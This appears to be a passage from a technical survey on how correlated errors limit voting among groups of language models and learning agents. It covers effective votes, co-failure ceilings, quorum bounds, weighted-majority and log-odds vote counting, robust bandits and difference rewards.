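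Knight and Leveson tested only one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded that a multi-version system may be less reliable than it would be if its versions failed independently, not that the method fails. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the extreme reliability life-critical systems need, no experiment can establish that versions fail independently.

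N-version programming was long used only in safety-critical engineering because it was expensive. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models now make extra versions cheap. Whether these versions fail independently depends on how similar the models' errors are.

### Shared errors among language models

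Language models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on about 12,000 questions and of 71 models on about 14,000. Across all pairs of the 349 models, when both models missed a question, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For the 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%.

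This statistic measures whether two models give the same wrong answer when both err, not how often they err on the same question. The distinction matters most when there are many options, because a correct plurality can survive far more wrong votes if those votes are spread across different answers. Kim and colleagues found more agreement on errors between models that shared a company or an architecture, and also between accurate models, even from different companies. In the smaller collection, a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy was associated with 5.5 points more agreement on errors, while sharing a company was associated with only 2.2 points. The models a designer would most want on a panel therefore also tend to make the same mistakes.

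*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that 37 models all missed the same 160 questions on a benchmark of more than 12,000, with up to ten options each. If the models had guessed randomly among nine wrong answers, the most popular one would have drawn about 23% of them. Its actual share varied fairly evenly from 23% to 100% across the 160 questions, so on some of them every model gave the same wrong answer.

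Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how shared errors weaken a vote. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key for each of the 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones.

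The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. If the judges had the same individual error patterns but erred independently, their majority vote would have been right on about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although identifying that judge requires an answer key.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When they voted unanimously, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, which is consistent with the shared-failure model. Asking the models to reason step by step before answering raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46.

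Errors in the answer key probably explain some of the 51, because people disagree about many of these items and the key may be wrong where the judges agree with one another. Such errors can't explain the whole effect, because the nine judges still had only 2.7 effective votes on the items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. On a separate test with fixed answers, in which the judges picked the better of two responses, they had 2.0 effective votes.

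A panel with few effective votes can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges of product labels, and their mean error correlation of 0.36 reduced them to 2.6 effective votes. The panel still outperformed each of its judges.

For *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models. The models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model judged every item once at its most predictable setting and three more times with some randomness.

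Li and Hai report latent correlations, which are higher than the ordinary correlations above. They assume that each vote depends on whether a hidden score falls above or below a cut-off, and estimate the correlation between these scores. Models from different families had latent correlations of about 0.6. For members that err 20% of the time, this corresponds to an ordinary error correlation of about 0.37, close to what Kohli and *SynthAVE* found.

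In their model, shared error again leaves a floor under the majority's error rate. With members of accuracy p and latent correlation ρ, an unlimited majority errs at the rate

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6 this comes to 13.9%, so even infinitely many members would remove less than a third of a single member's 20% error. Correlations varied widely between pairs, and across most of the measured range the floor lies between 21% and 90% of a single member's error.

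Correlation also affects how many approvals a committee should require. Li and Hai chose thresholds on half of the items and tested them on the other half, varying the relative penalties for approving something bad and rejecting something good. A plain majority had an expected loss of 60.3 on their scale. Fitting the threshold to the penalties, while still assuming independence, lowered the loss to 52.5, and also accounting for the measured correlations lowered it to 50.8. The last two methods chose different thresholds in about 41% of cases, but most of the improvement came from considering the penalties.

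Model families matter most when one of them has many votes. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, and five were Qwen2.5-VL models. Errors had a correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. Depending on the benchmark, the 17 models were equivalent to 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters. On 2.5% of the questions in the main benchmark, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

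In Bugaud's simplest remedy, each family settles on one answer and the families then vote. This raised accuracy on those questions from zero to 26%, but it also gave weak families more influence, which lowered accuracy by 1.5 points on the much larger set of questions that the ordinary vote already handled well. Overall, the gains and losses nearly cancel. A version that gave accurate families extra weight did better, with 87.2% overall accuracy against 86.7% for the ordinary vote.

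### The co-failure ceiling

If every member is wrong, no way of choosing among their answers can produce the right one. Chen turns this into a limit. Let β be the co-failure rate, the fraction of questions that all members miss. Any rule whose output is always one of the members' answers then has an accuracy of at most

$$1-\beta .$$

The limit applies to votes with any weights, routers that send each question to one model, and cascades that try a cheap model before an expensive one. A group can therefore beat its best member by at most that member's error rate minus β, the share of questions that every member gets wrong. If the best member errs on 20% of questions and β is 5%, perfect selection would gain 15 percentage points. Rules that compose a new answer, for example by letting members correct a shared solution, can exceed the limit.

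A majority vote usually stays well below the ceiling. In the nine-member example with the common cause, all nine are wrong on 1.9% of questions, so the ceiling is 98.1%. The majority is right only 93.1% of the time. Most of its errors occur when five to eight members are wrong and the others are right.

Chen's June 2026 paper also reported a surprisingly high β in tests of 67 models from 21 providers. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, every model missed the same 17 of 330 questions. That made β 5.2%, about two and a half times what a statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted.

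An audit later traced all 17 failures to evaluation errors. According to the project's own account, *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026, updated in September), 16 were grading defects and one was a truncated answer. Some reference answers, such as "x=5", were in a form that no response could match. With correct grading, every one of the 330 questions is answered correctly by at least one model. The best model scores 98.8%, so perfect selection among the models' answers would add only 1.2 points.

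Other results changed too. Chen had asked models 79 graduate-level science questions without the usual answer options, and all of the models failed on 10 of them. Most of those 10 turned out to be unanswerable without their options. Among 54 questions that did make sense without options, there were none that every model failed. There were four under a stricter rule that counted an answer as right only if all five judges accepted it. In the corrected results, the models all fail together on only one multiple-choice question out of 124, which blind raters found ambiguous.

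The theorem and the proof about pairwise correlations still hold because they don't depend on these data, but the audit removed the evidence that a large pool of current models shares many complete blind spots. Finding zero cases in 330 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. A low β also gives little assurance that a simple majority vote will be right, since the vote fails as soon as more than half of the members do.

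A wrong answer key looks exactly like a common cause that misleads every member. The 160 questions that all 37 models missed in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* may include some with wrong answer keys. Anyone who measures shared failure should read the questions that every member missed before drawing conclusions from them.

### Honest quorums

Byzantine agreement procedures protect a group against members that lie, contradict themselves or fall silent, but not against members that follow every rule and are mistaken. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) describes how such mistaken members can certify a wrong decision. A quorum is the number of signed approvals that a decision needs, and "honest" here means only that members obey the protocol.

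In their example, several AI agents review a request to let a software account change a company's live systems, which it could previously only read. Each agent receives the same evidence, signs one vote and answers on time. Enough of them approve, and the change goes through, although it breaks a rule meant to keep those systems isolated. An auditor who looked only at the signatures would find nothing wrong.

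He and Yu prove that no rule based only on who voted and how can exclude a shared mistake. Any set of votes that such a rule accepts could have come from members who were right or from members who all made the same mistake, and the rule must treat both cases alike. To guarantee a valid decision, the group also needs something like an independent check of the result, sound outside evidence or a measured limit on how many members can be wrong together.

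With such a limit, a group can choose its quorum. Suppose that at most f of N members are Byzantine, that at most e of the others would approve the same invalid request, and that at most u of the others would fail to approve a valid one. The number of approvals k then has to satisfy three conditions:

$$k > f+e, \qquad k > \frac{N+f}{2}, \qquad k \le N-f-u .$$

The first stops an invalid request from collecting enough approvals. The second stops two conflicting requests from both succeeding, because any two quorums then share a non-Byzantine member, which signs only once. The third lets valid requests pass even when the Byzantine members withhold their votes.

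In a group of eleven with one Byzantine member, the second condition requires seven approvals. Seven are also enough against a common cause that misleads up to five of the other members, and valid requests still pass if no more than three of the others fail to approve. If a common cause can mislead seven of the others, the group needs nine approvals, and a valid request fails if the Byzantine member and two others withhold approval. If it can mislead all ten, the group would need twelve approvals, more than it has members.

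Estimating e is the hard part. He and Yu treat it as a bound that holds with a chosen probability, estimate it on test cases with known answers, and recommend re-estimating it whenever a model, its prompt or its sources change. High average accuracy can't replace this estimate, because e concerns the rare cases in which many members are wrong at once. Adding more copies of a model doesn't help either. If a common cause can make enough copies approve an invalid request, the chance of a wrong certificate is at least the chance of that cause, no matter how many copies there are.

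### How far mixing different models helps

Replacing copies with different models does lower the correlation, but often not by much. This table converts the measured correlations into the effective votes that nine members would have:

| Study | Closely related members | Members from different families | Effective votes from nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, repeated samples of the best model against a mix of models | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.2 → 2.1 |
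| Bugaud, models for images | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.4 → 1.7 |
| *SynthAVE*, judges of product labels | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.7 → 2.4 |
| Kohli, judges of sentence pairs | 0.44 | 0.39 | 2.0 → 2.2 |

The largest gain comes from using several models instead of one. Li and Hai found a median latent correlation of 1.00 between repeated answers from the same model, and a majority of three such answers reduced the expected loss by only 0.001. Using several model families instead of one helps less, and provider names are a poor guide to which models fail together. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective votes to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items.

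Mixing models can also hurt performance when they differ in accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible trios from 15 models and compared each trio's majority vote with its best member. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, the vote was on average 10 points worse, since two weaker models can outvote a strong one. But when the models were about equally accurate, three different models beat three samples of the best model by 2.7 points on average, and they did better in all 60 data splits Chen tried.

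The compute used for repeated samples could instead let one agent think for longer, and Anchan and Sen (2026) compare the two options in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. In their simplest case, an agent fails on a fraction ε of attempts, and its samples have correlation ρ. Extra samples then can't bring the failure rate below ρε. With ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.8, that limit is 16%, so longer thinking would be the better use of compute if it could lower one agent's failure rate to 10%.

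Even very different models can make the same error if they all read the same false document. He and Yu therefore count shared prompts, search results, tools and evidence, as well as shared training, as sources of correlated failure. They give no credit for diversity until measurements show that fewer members fail together. For a group that relies on one database, adding a second source may reduce shared errors more than adding a second model. If members talk before they vote, one member's error can also spread to the others.

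## Vote counters that learn whom to trust

A vote counter can get around the limit on rules that count only answers by weighting each member's vote by that member's track record. To keep these records, it needs feedback on the outcomes of earlier choices.

### The weighted majority algorithm

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, gave a simple method for two-option questions:

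1. Give every member a weight of 1.
2. On each question, add up the weights behind each option and choose the option with the larger total.
3. Look up the correct answer. If the group was wrong, multiply the weight of every member that was wrong by a fixed number β, which is at least 0 and less than 1.
4. Use the new weights for the next question.

If β is 0, a member permanently loses its vote the first time both it and the group are wrong. This works well if some member never errs, but if all members make occasional mistakes, they may all lose their votes. A larger β reduces a member's influence gradually.

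Suppose that β is one half and that a group of 100 has 90 consistently wrong members and 10 that are always right:

| Question | Weight behind the wrong option | Weight behind the correct option | Group's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 10 | wrong |
| 2 | 45 | 10 | wrong |
| 3 | 22.5 | 10 | wrong |
| 4 | 11.25 | 10 | wrong |
| 5 and later | 5.625 | 10 | right |

The weighted group makes four mistakes and then answers every question correctly. A plain majority vote would keep choosing the wrong answer by 90 votes to 10. If only one of the 100 members were perfect, the weighted group would recover after seven mistakes.

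Blum, in *On-Line Algorithms in Machine Learning*, gives a short proof that limits the number of mistakes for any group. With n members, the total weight starts at n. Whenever the group errs, at least half of the total weight was behind the wrong option, and halving that part removes at least a quarter of the total. After M group mistakes, the total is therefore at most n(3/4)^M. A member that has made m mistakes still has a weight of at least (1/2)^m, and the total can't be smaller than that. Combining the two gives

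$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^m \le n\left(\tfrac34\right)^M, \qquad\text{so}\qquad M \le \frac{m+\log_2 n}{\log_2(4/3)} \approx 2.41\,(m+\log_2 n).$$

For 100 members of whom one is perfect, this allows at most 16 mistakes. Littlestone and Warmuth also show that if k members do equally well, n/k replaces n, so with ten perfect members the limit drops to eight. The group in the example makes only four mistakes because its wrong members start with far more than half of the weight, so each time their weight is halved, the total falls by more than a quarter.

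The proof does not assume that members are independent or behave in any particular way, so it covers a Byzantine member that votes correctly for a while to keep its weight and then starts voting wrongly. The member loses half its weight each time its wrong vote contributes to a group mistake.

However, the guarantee is weak when even the best member errs often. If the best of eleven members is wrong on 200 of 1,000 questions, the limit is 490 mistakes, hardly better than guessing. Blum describes a randomised version that follows one member at a time, chosen with a probability proportional to its weight. Its expected number of mistakes is at most

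$$\frac{m\ln(1/\beta)+\ln n}{1-\beta},$$

which comes to about 240 when β is three quarters. Both limits compare the group with its best member, so neither promises the improvement over every single member that makes voting attractive in the first place.

Learned weights can also go out of date. Suppose that after 20 questions the 90 failed members recover and the other 10 become consistently wrong. The counter in the example makes one more mistake and then follows the 90, because their total weight never fell below 5.625. The same limits hold if the counter halves the weight of wrong members on every question, whether or not the group erred. But the 90 would then have almost no weight left after 20 questions, and the group would make 17 mistakes before they could win a vote. Littlestone and Warmuth therefore describe a variant in which no weight can fall below a floor. The number of mistakes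 caused by each change in which members are reliable then grows only with the logarithm of the group's size.

### Log-odds weights

The weighted majority algorithm can reduce a member's influence to almost nothing, but it can't make use of a member that is reliably wrong. A counter that is given each member's accuracy can use that member's votes if the members err independently.

Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be correct before anyone votes. A member with accuracy p votes A with probability p if A is correct and with probability 1 − p if B is correct. Its vote for A therefore multiplies the odds in favour of A by p/(1 − p), and its vote for B divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums:

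$$\log\frac{P(A\mid \text{votes})}{P(B\mid \text{votes})}=\sum_{i\text{ votes }A} w_i-\sum_{i\text{ votes }B} w_i,\qquad w_i=\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}.$$

The counter chooses A if the result is positive and B if it is negative. This always selects the more probable answer, so no other rule with the same information can be right more often. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding result for K options when mistakes are spread evenly across the wrong options. The weight is then log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)).

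| Member | Accuracy | Weight (natural logarithm) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Healthy but weak | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Random | 0.5 | 0 |
| Healthy with its output reversed | 0.2 | −1.39 |
| Consistently wrong | 0 | −∞ |

A very accurate member can outvote all the others combined. At an accuracy of 0.99 its weight is 4.60, more than the combined 4.16 of three members at 0.8, so it takes at least four of them to outvote it. Ai and colleagues prove that the weighted vote is strictly better than any single member unless one member's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined.

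A random member gets a weight of zero, so its vote is ignored. A consistently wrong member gets a negative weight, so its vote for A counts as evidence for B. On a two-option question, a member known to be always wrong is as useful as one that is always right. When five of the eleven members are consistently wrong, a plain majority is right on 26.2% of questions. Ignoring those five members raises this to 94.2%, and reversing their votes raises it to 100%.

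A real counter has to estimate accuracy from a limited record. If a member was wrong on all of 20 past questions, the counter might add one imaginary correct answer and one imaginary wrong one to avoid an infinite weight. The estimated accuracy is then 1/22 and the weight is −3.04, so the reversed vote counts for slightly more than two healthy ones. Reversing a member's votes is riskier than ignoring them, because if the member recovers, its correct votes count against the correct answer until the record catches up. Reversal helps less when there are more than two options, since ruling out one of five answers still leaves four.

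A member stuck on A votes A whether A or B is correct, so its vote leaves the odds unchanged and its proper weight is zero. But if A is correct on 70% of questions, the member is right 70% of the time, and the formula gives it a weight of 0.85. Three such members would have a combined weight of 2.54, enough to outvote a healthy member with an accuracy of 0.8 that votes B, even though B is then the more likely answer, with a probability of 63%. The formula fails here because it assumes that a member is equally accurate whichever option is correct, whereas the stuck member is always right when the answer is A and always wrong when it is B.

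A counter can avoid the error by estimating a member's accuracy separately for each correct answer. It can also shuffle the labels, as Ai and colleagues do, so that the correct answer is equally likely to appear under each. A member stuck on the label A then scores no better than chance. Language models can be partly stuck in this way. On one two-option dataset, GPT-3.5 Turbo chose option A 76% of the time, Qwen2.5-3B 21% and GPT-4o about 50%. Shuffling labels doesn't expose a member that always gives the same answer in substance, such as one that approves every request.

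Log-odds weighting also depends on agents making errors independently. Ten copies of an agent that all make the same errors would together get ten times the weight of one, although their votes contain no more information than a single vote.

### Learning to combine biased advice

Many vote counters get feedback only on their own choice and are never given the correct answer. A hospital that gives a patient one of five treatments doesn't find out what the other four would have done. It sometimes has to try a treatment that looks second-best, because otherwise it might never discover that the treatment is better. Computer scientists call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after slot machines, and call each option an "arm". In a contextual bandit, the chooser also has some information about each case.

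Abels, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making*, use the members' advice as that information. In their method, Meta-CMAB, each member gives every option a score between 0 and 1. If x is the list of scores for one option, the method predicts that option's reward as a weighted sum θ·x, with one weight in θ for each member. After choosing an option and receiving a reward r, it updates

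$$V \leftarrow V + x x^{\mathsf T},\qquad y \leftarrow y + r\,x,\qquad \theta = V^{-1}y .$$

This is ridge regression, a standard way to fit a weighted sum while keeping the weights from growing too large. A weight can be negative, so the method can invert bad advice without anyone marking it as bad. The matrix V also reflects which members tend to score options alike, so several copies of one member split one weight between them instead of each getting it in full.

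The same matrix gives a measure of uncertainty, xᵀV⁻¹x, which is large for patterns of advice that have rarely occurred so far, such as a disagreement between members that usually agree. The most successful version of Meta-CMAB tries an option when this uncertainty is above a threshold, and otherwise picks the option with the highest predicted reward.

Abels and colleagues compare it with two algorithms that look for the single best member. EXP4-IX shifts weight toward members whose advice would have earned high rewards, and usually ends up following just one. Meta-MAB treats each member as a slot machine, following one at a time and updating its estimate of that member only. Neither can outperform the best member available to it. The experimenters gave both algorithms an inverted copy of every member so that they too could exploit bad advice.

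The simulations used 4 to 128 members, 4 to 128 options and 10 to 10,000 decisions. In one type of problem, the options' average rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a member's error could range from 0 to 1. At an error of 0, the member's scores equalled the true average rewards, at 0.5 they were random, and at 1 they were exactly reversed.

When all members had similar errors, Meta-CMAB did worse as the error approached 0.5, then partly recovered as the advice became reliably wrong. It failed to learn only when every member was random, a case in which no method could have succeeded. When all members were similar and better than random, a simple average of their scores was close to the best possible, and Meta-CMAB only approached that performance. All the learning algorithms did better in groups with widely differing members, because they could exploit both the better and the worse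 ones. Averaged over the settings, Meta-CMAB overtook the best member after about 100 decisions.

Polarised groups had two clusters, with correlations of up to 0.9 between the members of each. Meta-CMAB lost performance as these correlations rose, because the members of a cluster increasingly repeated one another. The searches for a single best member had little to lose, and EXP4-IX even improved slightly. For N similar members whose scores have a mean squared error a and whose errors have a covariance c, the best weighted sum has an error of

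$$c+\frac{a-c}{N}.$$

With a = 0.09 and c = 0.03, nine members have an error of 0.037, and adding more members never brings it below 0.03. Even with learned weights, therefore, adding members can't reduce the error below a certain level, as with a majority vote when members share mistakes.

Abels and colleagues also tested groups of four people drawn from existing datasets. Meta-CMAB beat the other methods at telling real smiles from fake ones and at judging whether web pages were relevant to a topic. On a third task, picking the strongest emotion in a picture, the people were about equally good and a simple average did slightly better. Many of the smiles and web pages had no known correct answer, so the experimenters used a fifth person's answer instead. On those items the method was learning to predict another person's opinion, so its success is weaker evidence that it can find the truth.

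### Testing advice and blocking bad advisers

Members that can try options themselves don't need a trusted counter. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2020) studies members that all face the same options, such as the restaurants in a city, and exchange tips. Each member regularly tests a small fixed set of options and two others. Occasionally it asks a randomly chosen member for that member's favourite. If it isn't already testing the favourite, it drops the weaker of its two other options and tests the favourite instead. The best option spreads through the group this way.

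Regret is the total reward a member loses by not always choosing the best option. A member choosing alone among K options for T rounds has a regret proportional to K log T/Δ, where Δ is the difference in average reward between the best option and the next best. If n honest members share the exploration, K/n replaces K. But a single malicious member can cancel this gain by recommending each bad option in turn, since honest members that trust every recommendation have to test them all.

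Vial and colleagues solve this with blocking. If a tip received in round t turns out badly, the member ignores its source until round t². A bad tip in round 10 leads to a block until round 100. Another one then leads to a block until round 10,000, and a third to one until round 100 million. Honest members also give bad tips early on, when they have little data, but those blocks are short. With m malicious members, the long-run regret is at most proportional to

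$$\left(m+\frac{K}{n}\right)\frac{\log T}{\Delta},$$

so each malicious member costs about as much as one more option to explore. With 100 options, 20 honest members and 5 malicious ones, the factor in brackets is 10, compared with 100 for a member working alone.

This guarantee holds whatever the malicious members do, even if they collude or give good tips at first to gain trust. It also doesn't require an honest majority, because honest members check every tip against their own rewards instead of counting votes. Bad tips can still waste their time. With 40 malicious members, the factor would be 45, still less than half of 100, even though the 40 would easily outvote the 20 honest members.

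Blocking can backfire when members can talk only to their neighbours in a network. *Robust Multi-Agent Bandits Over Undirected Graphs* (Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant, 2022) shows that honest members with little data can keep blocking one another, which can stop the best option from spreading. In the paper's worst case, honest members form a line and share a malicious neighbour, and the time the best option takes to reach the end of the line can grow doubly exponentially with the line's length. In simulated random networks, the original blocking rule could do worse than no blocking when half of the possible links existed, and worse than working alone when only a quarter did.

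Under the improved rule, a member blocks the source of a bad tip only if the member's own favourite hasn't changed recently. Honest members therefore block one another less early in learning, when their favourites change often. In the long run, only malicious members directly connected to an honest member add to that member's regret.

### Scoring members by agreement

All of these methods use outcome feedback. Without it, a counter might score members by how often they agree with the group, but this can make a bad group worse. For example, the group of 90 consistently wrong and 10 perfect members recovered when the counter halved the weight of each member that answered incorrectly. If the counter instead halves the weight of each member that disagrees with the group's answer, the perfect members' total weight falls from 10 to 0.625 after four questions, while the wrong members' total stays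 at 90.

Agreement works quite well as long as the majority is usually right. The table shows how often members of the group of eleven agree with a plain majority when healthy members have an accuracy of 0.8:

| Consistently wrong members | Majority is right | A healthy member agrees with it | A consistently wrong member agrees with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.4% | 79.6% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 26.2% | 46.2% | 73.8% |

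With two consistently wrong members, the agreement rates are close to the members' true accuracies. With five, the failed members look reliable and the healthy ones look slightly worse than random. A counter that put these rates into the log-odds formula would give positive weight to the five failed members and negative weight to the six healthy ones. The group would then get every question wrong, even worse than with a plain majority.

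Agreement can also distort what members themselves learn. *Multi-Agent Learning with Cooperation-Driven Optimization Dynamics* trains five small neural networks to classify images. Training reduces a score called the loss, which in this case is

$$L\,(L+\lambda G),$$

where L is the network's loss on the true label, G is its penalty for differing from the group's answer, and λ sets how much the group matters. The penalty is smaller for networks that are more confident.

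The leave-one-out variant is meant to keep a wrong majority from penalising networks that were right. It compares each network only with the majority of the other four, so a network's own vote no longer influences its target. This doesn't protect a correct network when most of the others are wrong, because leaving out a correct vote can only make the target worse. If three of the five networks choose the same wrong class, each of the two correct networks faces a majority of three to one instead of three to two.

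The true label gives better protection. Because L multiplies the whole expression, a network that already fits the true label well has a small loss even when the group disagrees with it. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, the plain majority, its leave-one-out variant and two methods based on weighted averages performed similarly. Only the method that used a randomly chosen network's answer as the target did clearly worse, performing about as well as one large network trained alone. None of the networks in these tests was faulty, so wrong majorities probably became rare as training went on.

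### Estimating accuracy from agreement between pairs

If members err independently, a counter can learn more from how often each pair agrees than from agreement with the majority. On two-option questions, members with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree at a rate a₁₂ that satisfies

$$2a_{12}-1=(2p_1-1)(2p_2-1),$$

because they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Three members give three such equations, which are enough to find all three accuracies:

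$$2p_1-1=\pm\sqrt{\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}} .$$

For example, suppose the first and second members agree on 74% of questions, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. The solution with the plus sign gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, without using any correct answers. But the minus sign gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which fit the data equally well. Choosing between the two solutions requires outside knowledge that the members are mostly better than chance. Ai and colleagues assume that no member is worse than chance and suggest excluding any that are, though agreement rates alone can't identify them.

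One of their methods estimates accuracies from all the pairs at once and uses them in the log-odds formula. Another, inverse surprising popularity, modifies an earlier rule that picks the option with more votes than predicted. The new method compares the votes for each option with a prediction calculated from the other members' answers, as if each of those members had given a different answer from its actual one.

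Their example has two members that are always right and two that guess between two options. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied, so a plain majority vote that breaks ties with a coin flip is right 7/8 of the time. The modified rule is always right, because the two reliable members always agree with each other, while each guesser agrees with any other member only half the time. The earlier rule resolves the same ties in favour of the guessers and is right only 3/4 of the time.

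Ai and colleagues tested these methods on teams of four language models: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, a plain vote was 89.3% accurate. The estimated log-odds weights raised this to 90.4%, and the modified popularity rule raised it to 90.0%. The best single model scored 91.0%, but identifying it would require knowing the correct answers. On a dataset of human preferences between pairs of responses, the estimated weights raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7%, slightly above the best model's 73.1%.

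The gains were larger, but accuracy was much lower, on MMLU questions where at least two of the four models gave the same wrong answer. A plain vote was right on 17.2% of these questions, the modified popularity rule on 18.7% and the weighted vote on 24.8%. The correct option can get at most two of the four votes on such a question, so it can at best tie in a plain vote. Better weights can settle some ties correctly, but they help much less when most of the models are wrong.

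### Members that learn when to abstain

In Karge's model, members filter themselves out by abstaining when their records give them too little confidence. Each member must have had feedback on earlier questions, but the group needs none on the question it is deciding.

In the simulations, half of the members had an accuracy of 75% and the other half 35%, and all of them answered 19 practice questions before the final vote. A member with no initial opinion and a confidence threshold of 50% votes if it got at least ten of the 19 right. By the binomial formula, 99.1% of the stronger members pass this test and only 8.7% of the weaker ones. The average accuracy of those who vote is about 72%, compared with 55% for the whole group. Groups that used this kind of test beat groups in which everyone voted, even when the stronger members began with too little confidence and the weaker ones with too much.

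A filter that is too strict also excludes good members. At a threshold of 95%, a member needs 14 correct answers out of 19, and about 67% of the stronger members reach that. At 99.9%, a member needs 17, and only 11% of the stronger members reach that. In a group of 50, fewer than three of the 25 stronger members would then vote on average. Accordingly, in Karge's simulations the group's accuracy falls at very high thresholds, while the accuracy of a group without a filter stays roughly the same.

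Abstention handles random and consistently wrong members well if they follow the rule, but it discards the information a counter could gain by reversing the votes of a consistently wrong member. A Byzantine member can ignore the rule and vote. A counter that has the practice results could enforce the rule, but it would then depend on outcome feedback again. The model also assumes that members err independently and that each has a fixed accuracy, so a good record does not show whether members share a cause of error.

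## Healthy learners that make up for failed ones

Learned voting weights can reduce a failed member's influence, but each healthy member still casts only one vote. In other collectives, the members' actions add up to a total, and healthy members can change their actions to offset a failed member's. If one of ten pumps filling a tank stops, the other nine can run faster. Healthy members don't need to identify the failed one, as long as each can detect whether changing its own action improves the result. Whether a member that learns from rewards can detect this depends mostly on what the reward measures.

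### A reward for each member's own contribution

Suppose that each of 100 members adds 0 or 1 to a total, that a higher total is better, and that every member receives the total as its reward. Choosing 1 instead of 0 raises a member's reward by 1, but while the other 99 are still choosing at random, their sum has a standard deviation of about 5. A member would have to try each action about 200 times before the difference between its two average rewards was twice the standard error. This number grows in proportion to the size of the group, so in a group of 1,000 a member would need to try each action about 2,000 times.

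A difference reward removes most of this noise. It is the group's score minus the score that the group would have had without the member. If G is the score, z the actions of all members and z₋ᵢ the actions of everyone except member i, the reward is

$$D_i = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

The subtracted term does not depend on member i's action. If the others' actions stay the same, changing member i's action therefore changes its reward by exactly as much as it changes the group's score. In the example, the reward is the 0 or 1 that the member added, so trying each action once is enough.

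Tumer, in *Designing Agent Utilities for Coordinated, Scalable and Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), names two properties that each member's reward needs. A reward is "factored" if it rises whenever the member's action raises the group's score, and it has high "learnability" if it depends much more on the member's own action than on everyone else's. The group score is perfectly factored but hard to learn from, while a purely private reward may be easy to learn from and still lead the group to a bad result.

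Tumer tested difference rewards on a problem that the physicists Challet and Johnson had posed. Each of N measuring devices reads too high or too low by a fixed amount, its distortion a. The group has to select devices whose distortions cancel out, so that the average reading is as accurate as possible. If nⱼ is 1 when device j is on and 0 when it is off, the error is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\left|\sum_j n_j a_j\right|}{\sum_j n_j},$$

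and the group's score is −ε. Each device has its own learning member, which decides only whether the device is on.

If three devices with distortions of 0.6, −0.5 and 0.3 are all on, the distortions sum to 0.4, so the error is 0.4/3, or about 0.133. Tumer used two forms of the difference reward: the removal form, which is the D defined above, and the comparison form, which instead subtracts the average score over the member's possible actions. With two equally likely actions, this second reward equals half the difference between the score for the action taken and the score for the other one.

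| Device | Distortion | Error without it | Removal reward | Comparison reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.100 | −0.033 | −0.017 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 0.450 | +0.317 | +0.158 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.050 | −0.083 | −0.042 |

Both forms favour switching off device 3. Once it is off, its member gets a removal reward of zero whether or not switching off was right, because removing a device that is already off changes nothing. The comparison reward becomes +0.042, which shows that the choice was right. The removal form therefore gives information only about the action "on", and Tumer estimates that it has half the learnability of the comparison form on this problem.

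The table also shows that neither form prevents members from overcorrecting when they act at the same time. Devices 1 and 3 both have negative rewards, and switching off either one alone would reduce the error. If both members switch off their devices at once, only device 2 stays on and the error rises to 0.5.

Neither form requires much communication. The system broadcasts the number of devices that are on and the signed sum of their distortions, and each member calculates its reward from these two numbers and its own device's distortion.

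### Switching off up to half of the members

Tumer deliberately kept the learners simple. Each one stored its past actions and rewards, and estimated the value of "on" and "off" as averages that gave recent rewards more weight. It then chose "on" with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(V_{\text{on}}-V_{\text{off}})/T}},$$

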